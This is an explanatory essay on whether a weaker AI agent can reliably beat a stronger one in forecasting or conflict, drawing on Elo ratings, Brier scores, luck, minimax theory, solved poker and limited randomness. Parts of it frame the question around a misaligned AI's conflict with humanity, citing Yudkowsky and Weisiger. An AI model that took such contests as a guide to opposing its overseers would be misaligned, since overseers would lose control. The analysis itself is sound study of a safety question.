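# Can a weaker AI agent reliably beat a stronger one in forecasting or conflict?

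## What would it mean for a weaker AI to beat a stronger one reliably?

AI systems of widely differing capability increasingly compete with each other in forecasting tournaments, in markets, and in attacking and defending computer networks. How much a gap in capability decides these contests is an open question. The more capable system might win nearly every time, or chance, secrecy and the rules might often let the weaker one win. The answer matters for military planning, and for the hope that people, or AI systems they already trust, could compete successfully against a more capable machine.

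In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that superior intelligence gives less of an advantage than people expect. Weisiger considers what would happen in war if one country had artificial general intelligence, an AI that makes better and faster decisions than humans do. Weisiger's reason is that opponents in war learn to avoid being predictable, and against such opponents even a perfect intelligence will "lose a significant portion of the time".

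Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, used chess to argue the opposite in a short 2023 talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Effective Altruism Forum). People who play Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, can't predict the moves that will beat them, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. But Yudkowsky says, "I can predict who wins the game," and he expects a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI to go the same way. He and Nate Soares repeat the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Adler explains in a review, the book calls the path a "hard call" and the endpoint an "easy call". For example, we can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt even though nobody can follow its molecules.

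The record in chess supports Yudkowsky. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. It is harder to say whether the rest of the world resembles chess. According to Lawfare's review of the same book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a side that loses three wars in ten loses a significant portion of them and still wins most. Weisiger never suggests that the less intelligent side would win more often than it lost over the long run, and Yudkowsky clearly thinks it would not. Asking whether it ever could requires careful definitions of "weaker" and "beat".

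### Weaker in general, stronger at one thing

"Stronger" and "weaker" here refer to general capability. The stronger AI does better across many tasks, or against many opponents, and the weaker one does worse. The contest in question has to be left out of this measurement, because if "weaker" meant "loses more often in this contest", a weaker AI could never win reliably, by definition.

An AI can be much less capable than another overall and still be stronger at a particular contest. *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) describes a version of Stockfish that plays chess far better than any human on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor from 1995, with 64 megabytes of memory. Because it can only play chess, it is far less capable overall than a current chatbot, but the chatbot would not be the favourite in a chess match between them. If the chatbot could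 run its own copy of Stockfish on modern hardware, it would have the advantage, so the stronger side in a contest depends a lot on what the rules allow each side to use.

Specialising is therefore one way for a weaker agent to win, though a narrow one. In the harder cases, the stronger agent is also better at the thinking the contest requires, so the weaker agent needs some other advantage.

### Winning once, avoiding defeat, winning on average

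In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Garry Kasparov. It was the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer at regular time controls. Kasparov then won three of the remaining five games and drew two, taking the match 4–2. A single win proves that winning is possible, but it is poor evidence about the next game. People who cite famous upsets often overlook how many attempts came before and after.

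Avoiding defeat is different from winning. Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion in 2006, drew four games out of six against the program Deep Fritz and lost the other two. In some contests, a weaker player may be able to avoid losing even to a perfect opponent. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) claims that chess is one of these contests because it is "essentially a draw", so a player who calculates deeply enough can always get at least that result. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, calls the claim "somewhat provocative" and does not offer it as a proof. If he is right, a player somewhat short of perfect could draw every game against a perfect one.

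The value of a draw depends on what the weaker side wants. A draw is a success for a country that only wants to keep its territory or a company that only wants to keep intruders out of its network, but a failure for an attacker.

The most demanding standard requires the weaker AI to have a better than even expected result over many repetitions. Six games are weak evidence of this. Deep Blue won its 1997 rematch with Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, but two equal players would often finish with a gap that size. Some contests happen only once. Yudkowsky's worry about a smarter AI is partly that humanity would get no second attempt. For a contest like that, the repetitions are hypothetical, and the question is whether the weaker side's chances were better than even before it began.

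### From a rating gap to an expected score

Chess players have a standard way of putting numbers on this. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is an estimate of strength from past results. After each game the winner takes points from the loser: a lot of points if the result was a surprise, few if it was not. The difference between two players' ratings then predicts the expected score, which is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's,

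expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For the weaker side, d is negative. At a gap of 200 points, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, and 1/4.16 is about 0.24.

| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score | Stronger side's expected score | Ratio of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 36% | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 points | 24% | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 points | 9% | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 points | 1% | 99% | 100 to 1 |

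Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten. Carlini estimates the Pentium program's rating at 3300, give or take 87 points. Kasparov's was just under 2800, so he could expect to score about 5% of the points against it. TechSpot puts Stockfish on modern hardware at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against it.

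An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so the same score can reflect different chances of winning. Carlsen's one point could come from one win and 99 defeats, or from two draws and 98 defeats. A player with an expected score of 25% might win one game in four and lose the rest, or might draw half the games and never win. The formula gives only the combined score, so it can't be used to work out how often a weaker player would win rather than draw.

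It also rests on some large assumptions, above all that each player's strength is a single number and that only the difference between two players' numbers affects the result. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, worked out what happens when this is false. Suppose three programs beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 76% against A. If the organisers schedule only A against B and B against C, the ratings will settle with A 200 points above B and B 200 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would score 91% against C. In fact A would score 24%. If they schedule only B against C and C against A, A finishes last of the three.

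Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever the true advantages between players are not additive (A's advantage over C is not always the sum of A's over B and B's over C), there are two match schedules that will give the same players different final ratings. Which agent looks stronger can then depend partly on who played whom.

The formula can go wrong even without a circle, because it assumes that differences in strength add up. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A has to be 400 above C. A game can have a clear ranking of players and still break that rule. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved that the Elo score fails on some very simple games of this kind, and their alternative ranking system predicted results in real games significantly better than Elo did.

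Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. In *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, Banks posted a list from early 2026 with ten programs above 4000 Elo and Stockfish 18 on top at 4103, although Friedel thinks nobody can get past about 4000 at chess. That list includes only programs, and they play Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, so the difference between 4103 and Carlsen's rating isn't a useful measure.

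### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters compete by assigning probabilities to the same set of events, not by making moves against each other. Once the outcomes are known, the usual way to compare forecasters is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better, and a perfect score is 0.

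A forecaster gives an 80% chance that a bill will pass and a 30% chance that a minister will resign. The bill passes and the minister stays. The forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the bill and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the minister, for an average of 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.5² = 0.25 each time, whatever the outcome. A forecaster who averages more than 0.25 over many questions would have scored better by doing the same.

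In forecasting, winning reliably has to mean getting a lower average Brier score over many questions, because a weaker forecaster can win most of the questions and still do worse overall. This can happen because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose each event in a long run has a 70% chance of happening, and the stronger forecaster says 70% each time while the weaker one says 90%. The weaker forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, 0.01 against 0.09, so it wins about seven questions in ten. On the other three it scores 0.81 against 0.49. Over the whole run, the stronger forecaster averages 0.21 and the weaker one averages 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

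### Matching pennies

Weisiger's argument relies on an idea from game theory, the mathematics of contests between decision-makers. The simplest game that illustrates it is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny to the second if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

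In this game, an opponent can take advantage of any habit. If the first player shows heads 60% of the time and the second player notices, the second player can show tails every time, win 60% of the rounds, and collect an average of a fifth of a penny per round. Game theorists call this exploiting an opponent, which means gaining from that particular opponent's predictable errors.

The first player can remove this weakness by tossing the coin. A rule that chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The coins match on heads with probability ½ × q and on tails with probability ½ × (1 − q), which add up to one half whatever q is. The first player therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, weak or strong. The second player can also guarantee breaking even on average by tossing a coin.

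So each side can guarantee itself an average of zero, and neither can guarantee itself more. The coin-tosser never gets ahead on average, even against an opponent who always shows heads and would be easy to exploit. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average result that each side can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. Here it is zero, but it can also favour one side. If the first player won two pennies on each match and still lost only one on each mismatch, the value would favour the first player, and the other side could not bring it back to zero however well it played.

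### What might close the gap, and what might widen it

People who argue that a weaker agent could compete with a stronger one cite several factors besides random play. The weaker agent may be lucky, or it may have an information advantage, meaning access to facts about the situation that its opponent cannot observe. The stronger agent may have flaws that a rival can find and exploit repeatedly. The rules may favour one side, as they do when a defender only has to hold out. There may also be a prediction horizon, a time beyond which no available method forecasts better than long-run averages, so greater intelligence no longer improves the forecast.

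The stronger agent may have more compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system or to run it while it decides. It may also reason better from the same facts, or be able to choose or reshape the contest. A reader made this last point in the discussion under Heninger's *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, arguing that a capable system asked for a way to solve a problem would come up with plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

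## How often does the weaker side win by luck, and does the luck last?

Suppose the weaker side wins 40% of rounds, with no draws, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points. The weaker side's chance of winning a match depends on the number of rounds.

| Length of match | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 40% |
| Best of 11 | 25% |
| Best of 101 | 2% |
| Best of 1,001 | less than one in a billion |

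To win a match, the weaker side has to win more rounds than it does on average. If it has a 40% chance of winning each round, its average is 1.1 rounds short of half in a match of 11 and 10.1 short in a match of 101, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Luck grows more slowly, because lucky and unlucky rounds partly cancel out. The usual measure of its typical size is the standard deviation, which is √(n × p × (1 − p)) for n independent rounds, each won with probability p. That comes to 1.6 rounds in a match of 11 and 4.9 in a match of 101. The weaker side therefore needs about two thirds of a standard deviation of good luck to win the short match and about two standard deviations to win the long one. It gets enough luck to win the long match about one time in fifty.

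A small advantage takes many rounds to show because the effect of luck grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A side that wins 49% of rounds is a tenth as far below half as a side that wins 40%, so it takes a hundred times as many rounds, about 10,000, to cut its chance of winning the match to 2%.

This arithmetic assumes that luck in one round is independent of luck in the next. If one lucky guess about the enemy's radar decides a hundred battles, those battles provide no more information than a single battle would.

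### How much luck different games contain

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, fitted Elo ratings to large sets of results from chess, poker, tennis and other games. In a game of pure luck, everyone's rating is about the same. The more skill matters, the further the ratings spread out. The table shows the standard deviation of the ratings in five games, how often a player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent should win, and how many matches that player needs for a 75% chance of winning most of them.

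| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Better player's chance in one match | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 105 |

Duersch and colleagues also replaced some chess results with coin flips. They had to replace about three quarters of the results before the ratings were as close together as they are in poker.

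These figures depend on the players as well as the game. If all players were equally good, chess would look like a game of luck too. An AI much better than any human could have a far bigger advantage over humans at poker than good human players have over bad ones.

Poker also shows the square-root rule. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) used records of real-money online games to identify the best and worst 1% of players over six months. They then drew hands at random from the same players' next six months. The better players were behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. They needed 1,471 hands to be ahead three times in four. In a comparison of the best and worst 10%, the better players needed 6,512.

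Luck matters much more in some team sports than in others. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) estimated the spread of team strengths in American leagues. Its estimates imply that a basketball team one standard deviation better than average should beat an average team 66% of the time on neutral ground, compared with 55% for a baseball team. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) examined about 163,000 baseball games and found that the team lower in the standings won 44% of them.

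Ben-Naim and colleagues then worked out how upsets affect championships, using a model in which the weaker team has the same chance of an upset in every game. A knockout tournament needs very few games, but even the weakest team may have a realistic chance of winning it. The weakest team almost never wins a league in which everyone plays everyone else. For the best team to be sure of winning the league, though, the number of games has to grow with the cube of the number of teams, so twice as many teams need eight times as many games.

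### Telling two forecasters apart

The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to compare two forecasters. Say they give probabilities q and r for the same event, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores on that question is

(q − x)² − (r − x)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2x)

Whether the event happens changes this difference by 2(q − r). The standard deviation on one question is therefore at most the distance between the two forecasts, and it comes close to that for events with roughly even odds. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses this to show that over N questions, the standard deviation of the difference in average scores is at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical distance between the two forecasts. If the true difference in skill is g, it reaches two standard deviations when

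N = (2δ/g)²

For forecasts that typically differ by 10 percentage points and a true gap of 0.02 in the Brier score, N is 100.

Even with that many questions, a real advantage would often not show up clearly. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) sets a stricter standard for comparing AI forecasters with market prices, requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage and only a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. If the forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 points, meeting this standard takes about 0.139/g² questions.

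| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Both calculations treat the questions as independent. Ten questions about the same election are worth fewer than ten.

Gaps between good forecasters are often at the small end of this table. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an AI system that scored 0.108 when the median superforecaster (someone picked for an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) scored 0.111. Confirming a gap that small would take about 15,000 questions on Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and thinks he probably got lucky.

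### Why the best forecaster often loses the tournament

Luck matters even more when there are many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions, with true probabilities ranging from 5% to 95%. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points would randomly forecast either 55% or 75% for an event with a true probability of 65%. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won, about 75% of the time when their error was five points smaller than the opponent's and about 90% of the time when it was ten points smaller.

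Aldous then entered 300 contestants at once, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, so having dozens of them in the tournament is like having one. The less accurate forecasters make different mistakes from each other. Most score worse as a result, but a few happen to err toward the actual outcome on most of the questions.

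Aldous adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them, so if every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster always scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. A contestant who is off by 20 points each time scores 29 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among 300 contestants, a few will be about three standard deviations luckier than average, so the winning score will be around 23, which beats the perfect forecaster's 25.

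So the winner is probably one of the weaker forecasters, but any particular one of them will probably lose. The paradox also depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous added 15 points to everyone's error, the more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, although the winners were still less concentrated among the most accurate than one might expect.

Aldous points out another weakness, that the model assumes forecasters' mistakes are independent. Real forecasters see the same evidence and are often wrong in the same direction, which makes it harder for a weaker forecaster to win by luck. Aldous also quotes research that gives good evidence that skill persists in real tournaments. Superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions.

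### When to gamble

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if only the winner gets a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters predicting a single event. The first thinks the event is 80% likely, and the second thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so by its own estimate its chance of the prize rises to 80%, even though its expected Brier score gets worse by about 0.02.

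Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, modelled what the other competitors were likely to submit and then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest that picks its winner without any randomness cannot always make reporting your true beliefs strictly the best strategy. They suggest holding a lottery for each question, with better odds for better forecasts, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the winner will almost certainly be the best forecaster.

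In other contests, too, the side that expects to lose should seek variance, meaning a wider spread of possible results, and the side that expects to win should avoid it. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) compares ten two-point shots with ten three-point shots. If a team makes 60% of its two-point shots and 40% of its three-point shots, it averages 12 points either way, but the variance is 9.6 for the former and 21.6 for the latter.

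Suppose the team is far behind and needs 18 points from those ten shots. With two-point shots, it must make at least nine, and its chance is 5%. With three-point shots, it must make at least six, and its chance is 17%. If the team is ahead and needs only 6 points, two-point shots are better, with a 99% chance against 95% for three-point shots.

A riskier strategy can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average score. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, considers a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-point shots. Switching to three-point shots lowers the team's expected score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%. Skinner calculates that the switch would be a mistake in a level game but improves the team's chance of winning once it is behind by more than about 0.39 points for each possession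 it has left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions to go.

Skinner also recommends that the weaker team keep the game short, for the same reason that it has a better chance of winning a best-of-11 match than a best-of-101. A team with almost no chance of winning a seven-game series against a much better opponent still has an almost even chance of outscoring that opponent in any given minute.

MacKay was once the leader in a forecasting tournament with a few games to go. He made his last forecasts more cautious, then realised that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers' odds. The colleague in second place had been submitting those odds all along, so the last games could hardly change the gap between their scores.

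If the difference between the two scores follows a bell curve, more variance can bring the weaker side's chance of winning closer to 50% but never above it. A lopsided gamble can raise it above 50%. If the 80% estimate in Witkowski and colleagues' example is right, the forecaster who says 95% has a worse expected score than its opponent but still wins four times in five. This depends on the opponent reporting its true estimate, since an opponent who expected the exaggeration could say 99%.

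### Contests that happen only once

A side with a 40% chance of winning a decisive battle has a 40% chance of winning the conflict, because no later battles can reverse the result. This gives the weaker side a reason to stake everything on one battle and the stronger side a reason to prefer a long series of small ones. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British admiral John Jellicoe had 28 modern battleships to Germany's 16, and he turned away from a torpedo attack even though this helped the German fleet escape. Britain already controlled the sea, so it had much more to lose than to gain from a gamble.

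A war happens only once, but it may consist of hundreds of engagements, and if their results add up, much of the luck averages out by the end. If the outcome depends on a single event, such as which fleet sights the other first, the luck doesn't average out.

A single result is also weak evidence of which side is better. Suppose that one of two AI systems would win 60% of contests between them, but nobody knows which. The system that wins the first contest has a 60% chance of being the better one. If a system wins six of 11 contests, the chance is still 60%, because five of its wins cancel out the other system's five. For a contest that can't be repeated, any estimate of the odds has to come from simulations or smaller contests, which may leave out whatever decides the real one.

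Repetition can even help the weaker side if it needs to win only once. A stronger side with a 99% chance of winning each contest has only a 37% chance of winning 100 independent contests in a row.

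## Can random play protect a weaker agent?

The weaker side can't control its luck, but it can choose its moves at random, which leaves a more intelligent opponent no pattern to find. Weisiger's argument about war depends on this. In a few games, random play protects the weaker side so well that no opponent can beat it on average, but in most contests it helps much less.

### The minimax theorem

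In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved the theorem behind this idea. It applies to any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, write it in terms of a table A of payoffs to the first player. The first player chooses a row with probabilities p, the second chooses a column with probabilities q, and the average payoff is pᵀAq. Then

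max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq)

On the left side of the equation, the first player announces its probabilities and the second player picks the best reply. On the right side, the second player announces first. Announcing first is a serious handicap for a player who can't randomise. In matching pennies, for example, anyone who announces "heads" will lose. Von Neumann proved that the handicap disappears if players can announce probabilities instead of moves. Both sides of the equation then equal the value of the game.

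So a weaker agent that knows the right probabilities for its moves could tell them to its opponent without losing anything. In matching pennies, an agent that tosses a coin breaks even on average against both a supercomputer and a beginner, so a weaker agent can't expect to do better than that by tossing a coin.

### Choosing at random among bad moves

Suppose players in matching pennies had a third option, to forfeit the round and pay the other player a penny. A player who chose among all three options with equal probability would lose a third of a penny per round on average to any opponent who never forfeited, even an unintelligent one. The theorem protects only players who choose each move with the right probability, which is usually zero for a bad move.

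In chess, both players see the whole board and take turns. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that a player in such a game can do as well as possible without randomising. A weaker chess player has to find the good moves among many bad ones, and being unpredictable doesn't help with that.

Finding the right probabilities can also take a lot of compute. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a defender divides its units between two targets, left and right, and an attacker picks one target to hit. The attacker is exactly half as strong as the defender's units combined. Whoever is stronger at the chosen target wins a point from the other side. Ties are broken at random on the left and go to the defender on the right.

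If the defender can find a split of its units into two groups of exactly equal strength, it can guarantee itself an average of a third of a point per attack by using that split two thirds of the time and making the left target stronger the rest of the time. A defender that can't find an equal split can guarantee only zero. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 units, and no known method finds an equal split quickly in every case. A defender with too little compute may therefore fail to find an equal split even if one exists, and so lose the guaranteed third of a point.

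### A solved version of poker

Poker players have to be unpredictable, because a player who bets only with good cards reveals that they have them by betting. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player version of the game with fixed bet sizes. This version has 319 trillion decision points, and the strategy gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising at each one.

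A perfect opponent who knew all these probabilities could win an average of 0.986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per thousand games. Professionals hope to win about fifty times as much from a weaker player. Bowling and colleagues imagine the perfect opponent playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. By the end it would be about 60,000 big blinds ahead on average, but luck would typically move the total up or down by 39,000. The published strategy would still have about a 6% chance of finishing ahead.

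Bowling and colleagues found the strategy by having a program play against itself. At each decision point, the program kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and it chose the actions with the highest totals more often. It went through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 years of work for a single core.

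Using the strategy takes far less compute than finding it, because the player only has to look up the probabilities and draw a random number. An agent that could do nothing else would almost break even against any opponent, however intelligent. This depends on the two players taking turns as dealer, because the dealer has an advantage of about 0.09 big blinds per game. An agent that never dealt would lose at that rate even if it played perfectly.

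Unlike tossing a coin, the poker strategy can also win, because some mistakes in poker cost money even against an opponent who never tries to exploit them. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report that people who played their program, Cepheus, online lost an average of 0.17 big blinds per game. Even the best fifth of those who played at least 500 games lost 0.087 per game. A stronger agent would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so the weaker one couldn't rely on them.

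Bowling and colleagues also tested older programs that only roughly approximated perfect play. The table shows how many big blinds per game they lost to Cepheus, and how many they would have lost to an opponent who knew their strategy and exploited it perfectly.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a perfect exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 0.022 | 0.235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 0.019 | 0.441 |
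| Hyperborean 2011 | 0.008 | 0.106 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a perfect exploiter could have won from it almost five times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. An agent can therefore do well in ordinary matches for years and still be very vulnerable to an opponent that can find its weaknesses.

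### Why larger games have no such guarantee

Two-player hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points if players can bet any amount, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019). That is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The minimax theorem still applies, so a safe strategy exists, but nobody can search the whole game to find it.

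Programs for this version of poker work on a simplified game instead. DeepStack, one of the first to beat professionals at it, considers only folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bets. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) puts the simplified game at about 10⁷ decision points. A strategy that is safe in the simplified game may not be safe against bets that the simplified game leaves out.

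It is also hard to check how safe a strategy is, because that means calculating how much the best possible opponent would win against it. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) describes new software that can do this calculation for games with up to 30 billion states, where a state includes everything that has happened so far. Researchers had typically done it for games 100,000 times smaller. Bowling and colleagues did it for limit hold'em by using regularities specific to that game.

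No one can list every possible move in a war or cyberattack, so the weaker side can't calculate probabilities for its moves that would guarantee a particular result. It can still benefit from being unpredictable.

### Running out of random bits

A player who tosses a coin in every round of matching pennies uses one random bit per round. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2018; first appeared in 2011) shows that if a player has fewer than n(1 − g) random bits for n rounds, the opponent has a strategy that wins at least g per round on average.

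Each round is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, so an average gain of g means winning a share (1 + g)/2 of the rounds. With 1,000 rounds and 900 bits, g is 0.1 and the opponent wins about 55% of the rounds. For example, if the player tosses a coin for the first 900 rounds and then shows heads for the last 100, the opponent would win about 450 of the first 900 and all of the last 100. Budinich and Fortnow proved that no other way of using the 900 bits does better against the best opponent.

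The proof assumes that the opponent knows the player's method but not the values of the random bits. The 900 bits have 2⁹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so the player has at most 2⁹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves. The opponent lists them all and crosses out those that don't match the moves so far. In each round, it bets on whichever next move is more common among the remaining sequences.

If the remaining sequences are evenly split between heads and tails for the next round, the opponent wins half the time but can cross out half the list, which gives it one bit of information. If they are split 75–25, the opponent wins 75% of the time, for an average gain of 0.5, and gets about 0.8 bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that winnings and information together always average at least 1 per round, so over 1,000 rounds they average at least 1,000 in total. At most 900 of that can be information, because 900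 halvings reduce the list to a single sequence. The opponent's winnings must therefore average at least 100.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game in which safe play requires randomness. In all of these games, the number of random bits a player needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

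### Pseudorandom play and broken cryptography

No real opponent could use the strategy in Budinich and Fortnow's proof, because 2⁹⁰⁰ has 271 digits. Against opponents with limited compute, a player can therefore use a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses.

Suppose a player generates its moves from a 256-bit seed for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. An opponent with unlimited compute could list every possible seed, and by Budinich and Fortnow's formula it would win at least 98.7% of the rounds. An opponent that could check a trillion trillion seeds per second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to check them all. If there is no faster method, this second opponent will win about half the rounds, as it would against a real coin.

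The reason is that an opponent that won noticeably more than half the time could be used as a test for randomness. Anyone could run it against an unknown sequence and see whether it won too often, and a good generator passes every feasible test of this kind. Budinich and Fortnow also show that a player with more compute than its opponent can manage with an even shorter seed, so this option is available only to the stronger agent.

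All of this depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Hubáček and colleagues describe their existence as the major open problem of cryptography. If one-way functions don't exist, secure generators don't either. Hubáček and colleagues proved that an opponent with feasible compute could then beat any player who used too little true randomness. They showed that the opponent's advantage would be "non-negligible", but not how large it could be.

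A stronger AI would only have to break the generator its opponent was using, not rule out one-way functions in general. Some widely used generators would be easy to break. For example, anyone who sees enough output from the Mersenne Twister, a common default in scientific software, can work out the rest. Cryptographic generators don't have this flaw, but a weaker agent can't assume that one nobody has broken yet will be safe against a much more capable opponent.

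The weaker agent could avoid the problem by using true random bits, which are easy to produce. Hardware that measures electrical noise can generate millions per second. The stronger agent would then have to read the bits or tamper with the device. A commenter on *Can noise have power?*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a chip that counts 1, 2, 3 and encrypts the numbers with a secret key. Its output would look random to anyone without the key.

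Another commenter recalls an early rock-paper-scissors contest for computer programs. One entry worked out the internal state of the random number generator and then chose whatever would beat the generator's next throw, so random play gave no protection against it.

### Yudkowsky and Aaronson on whether randomness helps

In his 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky argues that if randomness improves a method, the method was doing something stupid, and someone who knows what the mistake was can usually fix it without randomness. He imagines someone trying to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations by entering 0-0-0-0 over and over. Entering random combinations would be better, taking 160,000 tries on average. Going through the combinations in order would be better still, taking about 80,000 on average and never more than 160,000.

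He discusses an apparent counterexample in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a follow-up from the same month. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If the best expert makes m mistakes, a version that always follows the weighted majority makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that chooses yes or no at random, in proportion to the weights, makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n expected mistakes. With 16 experts and 100 mistakes by the best one, the limits are about 251 and 145.

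Yudkowsky attributes the different limits to different assumptions about what the environment knows. The first limit allows for an environment that can foresee every prediction and arrange events to make it wrong. The second assumes that the environment can't foresee the algorithm's random choices, so the advantage of randomness would disappear if the environment had a copy of the random bits. He predicted that the version without randomness would do better on real problems, where nobody foresees the algorithm's choices. A commenter simulated a simple case with independent experts and found that the version without randomness did better.

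Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the comments. He agreed that randomness never helps if the probabilities of different problems are fixed and known, because a random method is a mixture of fixed methods, and the best of them must do at least as well as the average. But randomness can help a lot in the worst case. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains exactly 250 ones, either all in the left half or all in the right half, and we want to know which. Someone who checks the bits in a fixed order may have to look at 251 of them, because an adversary could put zeros in the first 250 places checked. Someone who checks places at random will find a one after about four looks on average, wherever the adversary put them.

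Yudkowsky answered that he didn't dispute this, but he wanted people to stop saying "worst case" and say instead that they were assuming an adversarial superintelligence that could read everything except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description and called his field "mathematicized paranoia". He said computer scientists make the assumption because they don't presume to know which problems they will face, not because they believe such an adversary exists.

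They agree on the mathematics and disagree only about when to plan for the worst. A weaker agent in a conflict does face an intelligent adversary, and Yudkowsky accepts that in this case "entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence". His example is rock-paper-scissors, in which a random player wins a third of the rounds and loses a third against any opponent. But he doesn't expect randomness to help much against a smarter opponent who knows your methods, and writes that in a practical sense "you're just screwed."

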